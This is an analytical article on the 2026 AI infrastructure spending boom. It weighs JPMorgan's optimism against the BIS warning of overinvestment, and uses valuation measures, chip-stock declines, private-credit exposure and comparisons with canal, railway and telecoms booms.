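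Chip shortages also delay spending, which could make the boom last longer. C. C. Wei, head of the chip manufacturer TSMC, said in June that the company would be unable to meet demand for years, 华尔街见闻 reported. J.P. Morgan Asset Management expects chip demand to far exceed supply for another year. Orders that TSMC cannot fill in 2027 may support its sales in 2028, but some may be cancelled, because buyers often order more than they need during a shortage. Shortages also raise prices, so capex can increase without adding computing capacity.

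Late deliveries held down Microsoft's capex in the third quarter, even though the company still wanted the capacity. Brown argues that long building times also keep spending going after companies lose enthusiasm. Capex is therefore slow to show that companies have changed their minds. New financing should show it earlier, because companies raise much of the money in advance.

Local opposition is more likely to cancel a project outright. If a county refuses a permit, the company can still spend the money at another site. But sites with enough power are scarce, and moving may put the project at the back of another queue for a grid connection. If many places refuse at once, some of the spending will not happen.

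Texas is the most important test of whether spending can keep growing after the November elections. Its governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, is seeking a pause on new data-centre construction, EconoTimes reports. The state contains the Abilene campus and Beacon Point, which JPMorgan helped to finance. A pause would probably spare buildings already under way, so it would have little effect on spending in 2027. The effect could be much larger in 2028, when Goldman's forecast depends on projects that have not started. Hinojosa has not yet obtained the pause, and companies might rush to begin work before one takes effect.

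### A handful of buyers

Estrada warned in June that a few technology companies make most of the investment, so any slowdown among them could have a disproportionate effect. Microsoft alone planned about $190 billion of capital spending in 2026, roughly a fifth of the total for JPMorgan's seven companies.

If a company with a fifth of the group's 2027 capex halved its spending in 2028 while the other six grew theirs by 19%, the group's growth would fall to about 5%. One company's decision could therefore turn a good year for chipmakers into a nearly flat one, whereas it would hardly matter in an industry with thousands of similar-sized buyers.

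The buyers are also unlikely to decide independently. Several of them rent computers to OpenAI or Anthropic, and all watch the same evidence of demand, so bad news about one laboratory could lead several hyperscalers to cut their plans together. Suppliers are also becoming more dependent on this group. Qualcomm, known mainly for smartphone chips, expects more than $15 billion of annual data-centre revenue by its 2029 financial year. Cembalest titled a mid-2026 chapter on this concentration "All the AI eggs in one basket".

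Having few buyers brings some stability because those buyers are among the richest companies in the world. They can keep building through a bad quarter that would stop a small developer.

The end of spending growth will probably be very visible, because hyperscalers usually publish their spending plans within a few days of one another. JPMorgan thinks that by late 2027 or early 2028 they could forecast roughly flat capex for the next quarter. Its strategists say they cannot predict how markets would react. According to 中财网, lenders might welcome the news because steady spending would make the supply of new debt more predictable, but the strategists warn that the end of growth could unsettle investors.

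## What share prices say about a bubble

In a share-price bubble, investors pay more for shares than the companies' likely future profits justify. Overinvestment is a different problem, in which companies build more than customers will pay for. Investors can lose money on a company whose spending is profitable if they paid too much for its shares.

Suppose a company spends $10 billion on a data centre, and investors want to earn 10% a year. If the data centre earns $1.5 billion a year indefinitely, it is worth $15 billion and was a sound investment. But if the stock market values it at $30 billion, there is a bubble, because anyone who buys at that price earns only 5%. If the data centre instead earns $0.5 billion a year, it is worth $5 billion, half of what it cost, and the company has overinvested. Yet if the market values it at $5 billion, there is no bubble, because buyers at that price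 still earn 10%.

### Valuations in mid-2026

The usual measure of whether shares are expensive is the price-to-earnings (P/E) ratio, a share's price divided by a year's profit per share. A "forward" ratio uses the profit analysts expect over the next twelve months. Butters (2026), in *Earnings Insight*, puts the forward ratio of the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies, at 20.1 in late June, slightly above its ten-year average of 19.0. His employer, the data company FactSet, recorded 23.4 in September 2000, late in the dot-com boom. The ratio had fallen since October 2025, when FactSet put it at 23.1, because analysts had raised their profit forecasts faster than prices rose.

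A measure from the economist Robert Shiller looked much worse. It divides share prices by average inflation-adjusted profits over the past ten years, so one unusually good year does not make shares look cheap. Fortune (2026) reports that it reached 40.3 on 11 May. It had previously exceeded 40 only between January 1999 and September 2000, and the S&P 500 then took until 2013 to regain its level.

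The two measures differed because profits had grown so much. Shiller's ratio was about twice the forward ratio, which implies that analysts expected next year's profits to be roughly double the ten-year average. American shares were only a little expensive if the higher profits lasted, but as expensive as in the dot-com bubble if profits fell back to their average.

In the J.P. Morgan podcast, Mislav Matejka, JPMorgan's head of global equity strategy, gave evidence both for and against a bubble. He said the "Magnificent Seven" (Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Tesla) were at their cheapest in ten years in March, when his team advised clients to buy them. They were less of a bargain by June, because the S&P 500 rose by nearly 15% in the second quarter, its best quarter in six years, according to Chase.

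Matejka also said that the share of stocks beating global benchmarks over three months had fallen to a record low, and that AI made up almost half of the S&P 500. This concentration leaves investors less diversified than they may think. If AI shares make up half of an index and fall by 30%, the index loses 15% if other shares stay flat. The concentration does not prove that prices were too high, because a few companies may deserve most of the gains if they earn most of the new profits.

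J.P. Morgan Asset Management was reassured by how differently the hyperscalers' shares had performed. Over the year to 8 June, Alphabet's return was 125 percentage points higher than Meta's. This gap is evidence that investors were not buying hyperscalers indiscriminately, but it is weak evidence about chip makers. A bubble confined to chip makers' shares would also produce large gaps between sectors.

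Professional investors were worried about AI but still owned a lot of it. Dew (2026), in *AI bubble fears skyrocket 400% for fund managers*, reports on Bank of America's survey of 5–11 June:

- 80% of fund managers called owning chip shares the most crowded trade, a record for the survey.
- 56% thought AI shares were in a "boom" and 21% in "euphoria".
- 28% named an AI bubble as the biggest unlikely but serious risk to markets, up from 5% in April.

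More managers, 34%, named a second wave of inflation. *Revealed* (Baxter, 2026) reports that by July an AI bubble had become the top risk, named by 45%. Managers were split on whether the bubble already existed, with 48% saying no and 43% yes. They had nevertheless cut their cash from 4.1% of portfolios to 3.6%. A crowded trade is dangerous whatever the companies are worth, because most of the likely buyers have already bought.

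### When the profits come from the boom

American chip makers traded at 22 times forward profits in June, only one point more than the S&P 500 by J.P. Morgan Asset Management's count. Analysts expected the chip makers' profits to grow by 98% in 2026.

If a company pays out all its profit and investors want 10% a year, the fair forward ratio is:

1 ÷ (0.10 − *g*)

Here *g* is the yearly rate at which profits grow for ever. A ratio of 22 needs growth of about 5.5%, starting from profits that came from the hyperscalers' capex and had nearly doubled in a year. If capex fell and chip makers' profits halved, investors would have paid 44 times the lower profits. To justify that price, profits would have to grow by 7.7% a year for ever, faster than any large economy is likely to grow.

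South Korea is a more extreme case because it makes much of the world's memory chips, which were scarce. Financial News (2026) cites a forecast by the broker Eugene Investment & Securities that Korean chip makers' operating profit would grow by 640% in 2026 and 42% in 2027. At that growth rate, a share priced at ten times 2026 operating profit is priced at 74 times 2025 operating profit. In industries with large booms and slumps, shares often look cheapest just before profits fall.

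Asset Management acknowledged that unrealistic forecasts might be making chip shares look cheap, so it also compared their prices with the profit growth that companies had already achieved. Chip shares still looked cheaper than other AI shares. This counters the charge that analysts had invented the growth, but it doesn't show that the growth will last, because the past profits came from the same boom.

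The whole market's valuation had the same weakness. Butters reports that analysts expected technology companies' profits to rise by 63% in the second quarter, but by only 26% excluding chip makers.

Asset Management did not think chip makers could keep so large a share of the profits. In its "catch up" scenario, demand for AI grows enough that the hyperscalers benefit too. In its "catch down" scenario, the hyperscalers cut capex and chip makers suffer most.

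### The summer fall

The first sharp drop came on 23 June, the day before JPMorgan released its outlook. The PHLX Semiconductor Index (SOX), which tracks large chip companies listed in the United States, and the KOSPI, South Korea's main share index, had both closed at records on 22 June. On 23 June, the KOSPI fell by 10%, and its two largest companies, the memory makers Samsung Electronics and SK Hynix, each lost about 12%, according to The Korea Times (2026). Micron's quarterly profit of $28.2 billion lifted technology shares the next day, but Estrada describes the effect as brief.

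The table combines index levels from *Chip Stocks Plunge as the SOX Falls 6.4%* (Ehsan, 2026) and *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (Ehsan, 2026). The July figure is estimated from JPMorgan's statement that the index had fallen 30%.

| Date in 2026 | SOX | Below the June record | Above the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 June | 14,635 | – | 107% |
| 30 July | About 10,200 | 30% | 45% |
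| 30 September | 12,629 | 14% | 78% |
| 30 October | 10,689 | 27% | 51% |
| 30 November | 9,439 | 36% | 33% |
| 4 December | 9,362 | 36% | 32% |

Korean shares fell further. By 29 July, the KOSPI had lost almost 40% from its peak, or about $2.18 trillion, according to *South Korea $2 trillion stock rout breaks records* (Hunter, Wee and Lee, Reuters). Two days later it jumped 18%, but it still ended July down 22%, its worst month since the global financial crisis. *Crushed by Kospi rout, angry Koreans rip Lee* (Lee and Cha, 2026) adds that the exchange halted trading four times that month.

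Borrowed money made the fall steeper. Small investors, many of them using loans, had put about $54 billion into Korean shares in May and June, and brokers sold their shares when losses grew too large. Some had also bought new funds that multiply the daily gain or loss on a single company's shares. A fund that has $100 million of investors' money and promises twice the share's daily return needs $200 million of exposure to the share. If the share falls by 10%, the fund loses $20 million, which leaves it with $80 million of investors' money and $180 million of exposure. It now needs only $160 million of exposure, so it must sell $20 million while the price is already falling.

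Expectations had also become very hard to meet. SK Hynix reported a six-fold rise in profit on 29 July, and its shares fell 9.6% that day because investors had hoped for more.

Shares outside the AI trade did well. In late July, J.P. Morgan Private Bank (2026) found that health-care shares had gained more than 9% since late June and financial shares about 5%. The S&P 500 was just below its record. Investors seem to have moved more money from chip makers to other companies than out of the stock market.

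### The recovery and the autumn fall

Chip shares then recovered more than half their loss by the end of September. They fell again by 15% in October and 12% in November. The SOX had not lost more than 10% two months in a row since 2008.

The largest one-day fall came on 5 November, when the SOX lost 12.25% and the S&P 500 lost 4.4%. According to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks plunge as AI selloff sparks market rout* (2026), investors feared that the Democrats' election victories would lead to tighter limits on data-centre construction. Gioino's *Wall Street’s best post-midterm rally in 44 years lasted just one day* (2026) puts the day's losses at $3 trillion. Even so, the S&P 500 closed at 7,354, almost exactly its level on 25 June.

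Some of the autumn's news concerned single companies. A week after the election sell-off, Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive, according to headlines in 每日经济新闻's *美股半导体板块盘中普遍下跌，费城半导体指数跌4.29%* (2026). Nvidia's shares fell 4.3% in one session while those of its rivals AMD and Broadcom rose more than 5%, which suggests a problem at Nvidia rather than weaker demand for chips. *Chip Stocks Just Pulled a Whipsaw* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that chip shares soared later in the month after a chief executive was reinstated, then lost most of the gain the next day. Over November, Nvidia's shares lost 25% and Broadcom's less than 1%.

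The fall on 4 December had more to do with demand. The SOX lost 6.4% after reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier. OpenAI's sales had grown by nearly 50% in the third quarter, so a pause matters a great deal to anyone relying on that growth to pay for data centres.

### JPMorgan's August preference for chip makers

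On 3 August, after the summer fall, Matejka's team said it preferred chip makers to hyperscalers, especially if AI spending rose further. According to 凤凰网, the strategists expected investors to keep worrying that the hyperscalers' capex would not produce strong results. They thought investors had probably sold enough of their crowded chip holdings for prices to steady. But they no longer expected technology to lead the market, and favoured companies that benefit from general economic growth. They put American shares at 20.2 times profits, 21% above the 20-year median.

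Chip makers get paid when a hyperscaler buys their equipment, whether or not the equipment ever earns a return. According to J.P. Morgan Private Bank (2026), investors had tended to buy chip shares when they worried about the return on AI spending, and hyperscaler shares when they became confident that AI products would sell.

This protection lasts only while the hyperscalers keep buying. If hyperscalers spend less because their shareholders are worried, chip makers lose sales immediately, while the hyperscalers save cash. The advice looked good until the end of September. By December the SOX was below its July low, so someone who had bought at the bottom of the summer fall had lost money. However, the strategists had only said they preferred chip makers to hyperscalers, and chip makers' losses alone do not show that hyperscalers would have done better.

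### Crowding or weaker demand

In its December outlook, JPMorgan blamed the falls on crowded positions, forced selling and lower valuations, and saw no fundamental weakening of demand for AI. 东方财富网 reports that in May the bank's measure of crowding in momentum trades (buying whatever has recently risen) reached its highest level in about 40 years. AI upstream shares had since fallen by about 38%, and their forward P/E ratio was down to about 10.

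The events in Korea support this explanation, as does the rise in capex forecasts while chip shares were falling. But if forced selling pushed prices down, the earlier buying with borrowed money had probably pushed them above what profits justified, which would make the critics partly right about June. The explanation also fits December less well than July, because the OpenAI news two days after the outlook was about demand.

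Higher interest rates may explain some of the fall, even if there was no bubble and demand hasn't weakened. In the formula above, if investors want a return of 11% a year instead of 10%, the fair ratio drops from 22 to 18, and prices fall by 18% with no change in expected profits.

The low ratio in December is harder to interpret. If JPMorgan's AI upstream group resembles the chip makers that Asset Management measured in June, a 38% fall in prices would have lowered the ratio from 22 to about 14. The further drop to 10 would mean that analysts raised their profit forecasts by more than a third while investors were selling. At a ratio of 10, profits only need to hold steady for investors to earn 10% a year. Either the sellers were passing up a bargain, or they did not believe that the forecast profits would last. JPMorgan thought they were passing up a bargain, and that the selling might even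 prolong the AI cycle.

The falls mostly bear out Fabio Bassi's warning that crowding could cause a correction without ending the boom. Chip shares lost more than a third of their value, but the hyperscalers still planned to spend more in 2027. Lower share prices make it more expensive to raise the $400 billion of new equity in the June funding plan, but chip makers are not the companies that most need the money.

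The falls do not show whether June's prices were a bubble, because that depends on profits chip makers have yet to earn. The SOX was still 32% higher on 4 December than at the start of the year. The December price was too low if chip profits hold at the level analysts forecast, but even a ratio of 10 may have been too high if the hyperscalers stop increasing their orders in 2028 and chip prices drop.

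## How a spending race could end in a bust

The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which is owned by the world's central banks, made a strong case against JPMorgan's optimism in its *Annual Economic Report 2026*, published on 28 June, twelve days after Hamid's team raised its estimate to $5.5 trillion. The BIS thought AI could raise productivity considerably, and credited AI investment with helping the world economy through a year of higher American tariffs. But it worried that companies competing for the same market might together spend more than the market was worth, however useful the technology.

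Lichtenberg (2026), in *The central bank of central banks just released its flagship annual report*, points out that the BIS stopped short of calling the boom a bubble. His article, which Fortune published four days after "What bubble?", has a headline describing the same boom as "headed for a reckoning".

### Why no firm wants to stop first

According to the report's first chapter, *Progress and peril* (2026), the hyperscalers may be spending so much partly because they expect a few firms with the best technology to take most of the market. A firm that cuts back saves money but risks losing its place among the winners. *The AI investment race* (2026), a working paper the BIS published on 14 July, models this race.

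The paper cites Kai Konrad's 2009 textbook *Strategy and Dynamics in Contests*. A simple textbook contest shows the logic, though the numbers here are illustrative and do not come from the BIS.

Several equal firms compete for a prize worth *V*. Each firm's expected share of the prize equals its share of the total spending. If a firm spends *x* and its rivals together spend *S*, its expected profit is:

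*V* × *x* ÷ (*x* + *S*) − *x*

The firm keeps spending until another dollar brings in less than a dollar of expected prize. When all *n* firms reason this way, each spends:

*V* × (*n* − 1) ÷ *n*²

Five firms competing for a prize of $5 trillion therefore spend $0.8 trillion each, or $4 trillion together. Each expects to receive $1 trillion, for a profit of $0.2 trillion. If the prize is worth only $3.5 trillion, the five firms together lose $0.5 trillion.

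They could all do better by spending less, but none of them can rely on the others to do so:

| What happens | Firm A spends | Its four rivals spend | A's expected share | A's expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody holds back | $0.8 trillion | $3.2 trillion | 20% | $0.20 trillion |
| Only A halves its spending | $0.4 trillion | $3.2 trillion | 11% | $0.16 trillion |
| All five halve their spending | $0.4 trillion | $1.6 trillion | 20% | $0.60 trillion |
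| Rivals halve theirs and A takes advantage | $1.23 trillion | $1.6 trillion | 43% | $0.94 trillion |

If all five firms halved their spending, their profits would triple. But a firm that expected its rivals to do this would do best by raising its own spending by half. More competitors make the problem worse. Two firms would together spend half the value of the prize, and ten would spend 90% of it.

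Goswami (2026), in *The AI Investment Cycle*, likewise calls heavy investment the dominant choice for any large firm, and does not consider the result necessarily irrational or disastrous. Each firm in the contest also behaves sensibly, and the firms lose money as a group only if the prize is smaller than expected.

### What the BIS model adds

In the textbook contest, spending affects only who wins. Data centres also produce something customers want, so some of the spending is worthwhile for society even if every firm is trying to beat the others. The working paper compares how much companies invest with the socially efficient amount, beyond which further investment would cost society more than it is worth.

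The model assumes a "winner-take-most" market, in which firms pay for some of their investment with debt and with stakes in one another. It also assumes AI hardware is too specialised to be of much use to other industries. Its inputs come from company accounts and disclosed deals.

In the paper's cautious baseline, firms invest about 1.5 times the efficient amount. The ratio rises to about three when demand is less elastic, meaning that lower prices bring in fewer extra sales. New capacity then mostly lowers prices and moves customers between suppliers. If the same ratios applied to JPMorgan's $5.5 trillion, about $1.8 trillion of it would be excess in the first case and $3.7 trillion in the second.

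Firms can invest more than the efficient amount and still make money. The five firms in the illustration spend heavily just to keep up with one another, but together they make $1 trillion if the prize is as large as they expected. JPMorgan could therefore be right that the hyperscalers will stay profitable even if the BIS is right that they are building too much.

Debt makes a disappointment more damaging. Suppose a company buys $10 billion of AI chips, borrows $6 billion of the cost and then fails. The most likely buyers for the chips are other AI companies, which may be short of cash for the same reason. If the chips sell for $5 billion, the lenders lose $1 billion. If the company had borrowed only $3 billion, the lenders would have lost nothing. The low price also reduces what other lenders can expect to recover from similar chips, so they may demand repayment and force more sales.

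In the model, a bust is also more likely when firms commit money early to get ahead, because they cannot easily change course when bad news arrives. The BIS warns in its annual report that shortages of power and chips encourage such commitments, since companies sign long contracts to secure supplies. Alphabet, for example, has $924 billion of purchase commitments.

The annual report also uses a contest model, credited to the economist Phurichai Rungcharoenkitkul. The sector's surplus is defined as revenue minus capex and debt-servicing costs. In the bad scenario, AI is half as productive as expected and investors withdraw some of their financing. The surplus shrinks as capex rises and can become negative. The BIS scenarios cover roughly $2 trillion to $4.5 trillion of committed capex between 2025 and 2030, so JPMorgan's $5.5 trillion total is above that range if both count the same spending.

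The winner-take-most assumption is the easiest part of the model to dispute. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all rent computers to Anthropic, so a company with a weaker AI model can still earn money from a rival's success. The assumption fits the AI labs better, because customers can switch to whichever has the best model. It also fits Meta, which has no large cloud business. But if several firms can survive, they may compete on price for years, which would also reduce returns.

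### How the losses would spread

According to the BIS, a bust could start if AI revenue disappoints or if central banks raise interest rates sharply to control inflation. Sharp rate increases were a pressing concern in June because the war in Iran had closed the Strait of Hormuz, cutting oil supplies and adding half a percentage point to global inflation. The Federal Reserve has since raised rates without setting off a bust.

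If returns disappointed, investors could suddenly stop financing AI companies. These companies now rely much more on bond investors, according to *AI and the global economy*, a July 2026 BIS bulletin by Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues. AI firms raised $79 billion from bonds in 2023 and $243 billion in 2025. Their share of all bond sales by non-financial companies rose from less than 4% to about 8%.

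Hyperscalers could respond by spending more of their own cash, but many of their suppliers could not. The BIS singles out engineering and construction contractors, whose finances are comparatively weak. In March, American developers were planning or building more than 3,000 data centres, according to *After the AI Crash* (2026), a Vanderbilt University paper on the economic and financial crises that over-investment could cause. A contractor with $2 billion of work a year and a 5% profit margin earns $100 million. If a cancellation leaves it paying $150 million for idle workers and machinery, it makes a loss and may struggle to repay its lenders.

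Chip makers have much larger profits to absorb a fall in sales. But their order books protect them less than they seem to, because customers can still cut orders for undelivered chips, as Warren and Gildea (2026) note in *What 300 years of tech booms tell us about AI*.

Lenders might find it hard to tell which borrowers were in trouble. The BIS complains that companies disclose little about their private deals, and sees a risk that some have pledged the same asset to more than one lender. If two lenders each expect to seize the same $1 billion of chips, at least one of them won't get what it expects, and may not find out until the borrower fails. Circular financing would spread the losses further.

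A bust would hurt households through falling share prices. Aldasoro and colleagues calculate that AI firms made up 40% of the American stock market's value in 2025, up from 24% in 2022. In the technology busts that Warren and Gildea studied, share prices fell by a median of 58% within three years of their peak. If AI shares fell that far and all others stayed level, the American market would lose 23% of its value.

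Americans' shareholdings have more than doubled in value relative to income since 2010, so the same percentage fall in share prices would now cost them more than twice as much relative to what they earn. The BIS therefore expects such a fall to cut consumer spending more than it would have in the past. Foreign investors would lose too, because American shares make up about 64% of a leading global index.

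Companies outside AI might also have to pay more to borrow. Credit spreads tend to widen when shares fall, especially for borrowers below investment grade. The BIS says large simultaneous falls in the stock and credit markets are rare, and cites the 2008 financial crisis and March 2020 as precedents. Lichtenberg reports that Zhang Tao, the BIS's representative for Asia and the Pacific, thought an AI correction could unwind "much faster than previous banking crisis episodes" because hedge funds and private-credit funds supply so much of the money.

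Chip shares have fallen since June without setting off the rest of this sequence, so share prices can evidently fall a long way before orders do. A fall that began with AI customers cutting their spending would be more likely to set off the rest.

### Private-credit funds

The BIS already saw stress in one part of this sequence, private credit. Direct lending funds, which lend straight to companies, have quadrupled their lending to AI and information technology firms in five years, to about 15% of their portfolios. These loans are larger than the funds' other loans but have similar interest rates and maturities. The BIS questions whether lenders are charging enough for the risk.

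Some of the funds take money from ordinary savers, who had begun asking for it back in growing numbers. A fund cannot easily repay them, because it has lent their money to companies for years at a time. The BIS reports that some funds sold assets and returned money even when their contracts did not require it. Refusing would have put off new savers, but a fund that sells its best loans first leaves the remaining savers with the worst, which gives them a reason to leave too. It also has less to lend to the small and medium-sized companies that depend on private credit and employ many people.

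The 15% figure combines two kinds of borrower. Data-centre developers would be in trouble if demand for AI disappointed, while software companies might be in trouble if AI succeeded, because customers could use it in place of their products. Software shares fell in February 2026 because investors feared this. Lenders are therefore unlikely to lose heavily on both groups for the same reason, but they could lose money whichever way AI turns out. Several funds often lend to the same software company, so one company's failure can hurt many funds.

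Aldasoro and colleagues estimate that private-credit loans to AI-related companies totaled $200 billion in 2025, or 8% of all private credit, which implies a market of about $2.5 trillion. If half of those loans defaulted and lenders recovered 40% of the defaulted amount, they would lose $60 billion. That is 2.4% of the whole market, which would be painful but probably not ruinous unless a few funds bore most of the loss.

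This supports the view of JPMorgan's Stephen Dulake, who considered private-credit problems manageable in June 2026. But his bank's funding plan relied on $1.4 trillion of alternative capital by 2030, mainly private credit. At the same default and recovery rates, losses on $1.4 trillion would be $420 billion. Borrowers would repay some loans before then, and governments might supply part of the money, but the amount at risk in 2029 could still be several times what it was in June 2026.

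The BIS also points out that banks lend to private-credit funds and that insurers have ties to both. Neither the BIS nor outside investors can see clearly how large these connections are. A loss that is small relative to the private-credit market could still cause trouble if it fell on a fund that had borrowed heavily from a bank.

### Canals, railways and optical fibre

The BIS compares AI with four earlier booms: canals in the 1830s, British railways in the 1840s, electrification in the late 1920s and the internet in the late 1990s. In each, investors put more money into a real technical breakthrough than it could earn back. Investment then fell and the economy went into recession.

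The comparison shows that a useful technology does not protect its investors. It is little help in estimating the odds of a bust, because all four booms ended in one. The cause of the recession is also debatable in some cases. For example, bank failures and monetary policy did much to turn the downturn of 1929 into the Great Depression.

Warren and Gildea's count is a better guide to the odds of a bust. Gildea studied nearly 800 technologies over three centuries and found about 200 booms that needed large-scale physical construction. Three-quarters ended in a bust, including British bicycle makers in the 1890s and American nuclear power in the 1970s. That share depends on what he counts as a boom and a bust, and many of the technologies were much smaller than AI relative to the economy.

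*AI-conscious asset allocation*, a September 2026 report from J.P. Morgan Asset Management, examined five past booms in more detail, including railways, oil and gas, and America's highways. It found that early leaders ran into trouble in nearly every case. Some of the industries then went through long periods of competition, bankruptcies and mergers, while in others a single firm soon became dominant. Investors who correctly predict that AI will succeed could therefore still own the wrong companies.

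The consequences of earlier booms depended on who had financed them and how long the assets lasted:

| Boom | Who paid | Who lost | What stayed useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| British canals, 1790s | Shareholders | Many who bought late | The canals |
| American railways before 1873 | Bondholders, banks and shareholders | Investors in more than 100 bankrupt railways | Most of the track |
| Telecoms networks, late 1990s | Bondholders and shareholders | Investors in the companies that built the networks | Optical fibre |
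| AI data centres | Hyperscalers, lenders and new shareholders | Not yet known | Buildings and power equipment for decades, chips for several years |

Britain's first canals, from the mid-1700s, made good money for their backers by carrying heavy goods such as coal. Those returns attracted many new investors, and by the 1790s canal shares had become a bubble, according to Fortune (2024). The canals stayed in use long after many shareholders had lost money.

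The American railway crash of 1873 did far more damage because lenders had financed so much of the construction. It began with the failure of Jay Cooke's bank, which had been selling bonds for a railway across the northern United States. More than 100 railways went bankrupt and a five-year depression followed, according to *By 1873, The Railroad Boom Had Built Some Of The Largest Fortunes* (Tiarsmith, 2026). The Globe and Mail reports that a quarter of all American and British railways eventually went into receivership, in which a court-appointed manager runs an insolvent company.

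AI could become a larger undertaking than the railways. Van Nieuwerburgh's central forecast implies that American AI infrastructure spending will average 3.63% of GDP through 2032, more than in two earlier infrastructure booms, according to EconoTimes' *AI Infrastructure Scenario Would Top Past U.S. Investment Booms by GDP*. His is the highest of the main forecasts, so the others imply a smaller share of GDP.

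The telecoms boom is the closest comparison because companies built networks for a new kind of computing. They expected internet traffic to double every 100 days, or grow more than twelvefold a year, according to The Globe and Mail. Traffic grew quickly, but much more slowly than that. J.P. Morgan Asset Management estimates that only about 7% of the fibre was in use at the peak of the boom, compared with about 80% of data-centre capacity today.

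This difference makes an immediate collapse in demand for computing less likely, but it is weak evidence about demand in 2030.

Surplus fibre at least lasted for decades. New companies bought it cheaply after the bust and used it to offer services that the original owners could not have sold at a profit. In a Georgetown University paper, *The AI Infrastructure Revenue Gap*, Kshirsagar and Chen (2026) doubt that AI chips would help newcomers in the same way, because the chips have short useful lives. If JPMorgan's $5.5 trillion were spent in the same proportions as the budget for Van Nieuwerburgh's campus, only about $1.7 trillion would go on buildings and power equipment.

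After a bust, a surplus of chips would shrink as they failed or became too expensive to run, whereas unused fibre kept prices low for years after the telecoms bust. Chip makers might therefore recover sooner than the makers of telecoms equipment did, though the spending would leave society with less lasting infrastructure.

### Whether this boom is safer

In January, BIS economists judged the risks to the economy and financial stability moderate. They thought the boom depended on AI companies meeting very high earnings expectations, and noticed that share prices reflected much more optimism than debt prices. JPMorgan could fairly cite this in reply to the gloomier June report.

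The reply is now dated, though, because the hyperscalers have since spent far more than forecasters expected in January. By late July, Aldasoro and colleagues saw excessive optimism about AI as a key risk that could lead to overinvestment and weaker credit quality, but they did not predict a crisis.

Current revenue is a stronger argument against a bust. Warren and Gildea estimate that it covers 143% of the yearly cost of the data centres in service, whereas companies in past busts had built ahead of paying customers. The margin would disappear if revenue did not grow while the next data centres opened. To pay for everything that companies have committed to build over the next two years, revenue must grow by 64% a year, to about 2.7 times its current level.

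That looks possible but difficult. Cloud revenue at Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft had recently grown 51% in a year, and the AI part was probably growing faster. But the part that OpenAI pays for with investors' money would be at risk if OpenAI could no longer raise enough money.

JPMorgan's main defence is that the biggest spenders have large profits from other businesses. Alphabet can use its income from search advertising to keep building for years, so a sudden default is much less likely than it was for the railways of 1873, which had to stop laying track when they ran out of lenders.

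The hyperscalers' financial strength, which Asset Management's September report calls "a double-edged sword", also removes the usual limit on overbuilding. Jared Gross, who co-chairs the group behind the report, explained in Institutional Investor's *Investors Need to Go Beyond Traditional Diversification Rules* that in past booms, companies built too much, returns fell, and bankruptcies eventually cleared away the excess. The hyperscalers can stay in the race for longer, so they may go on adding data centres that earn too little.

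A hyperscaler that spent $200 billion a year on data centres worth only 70% of what they cost would lose $60 billion in the first year, and $180 billion if its profits allowed it to continue for three. Its lenders may still get all their money back, because the company can repay them from its search or shopping business. Its shareholders would bear the loss through lower profits and a lower share price. A bust among rich companies could therefore involve fewer defaults than the railway crash but take longer to show and waste more money.

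Gross wrote about the subject again in November in Chief Investment Officer's *Steering a Course Through the AI Capital Investment Boom*. He still expected AI to raise productivity and thought demand for computing far exceeded supply. But he also thought investors might be starting to apply closer scrutiny, and that even the strongest hyperscaler would eventually reach the limit of what it could subsidise.

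Asset Management's forecasts suggest that suppliers should prepare for a fall in orders even if AI does well. In September, its baseline forecast had annual spending peaking at about $1.2 trillion before the end of the decade. JPMorgan's credit strategists now expect $1.4 trillion in 2027, which is above that peak if the two forecasts count the same things. In Asset Management's more optimistic scenario, with "sustained demand", spending peaks at about $1.4 trillion and then settles at $1 trillion a year for many years. Chip makers and builders would then lose almost 30% of that business even though customers kept buying AI.
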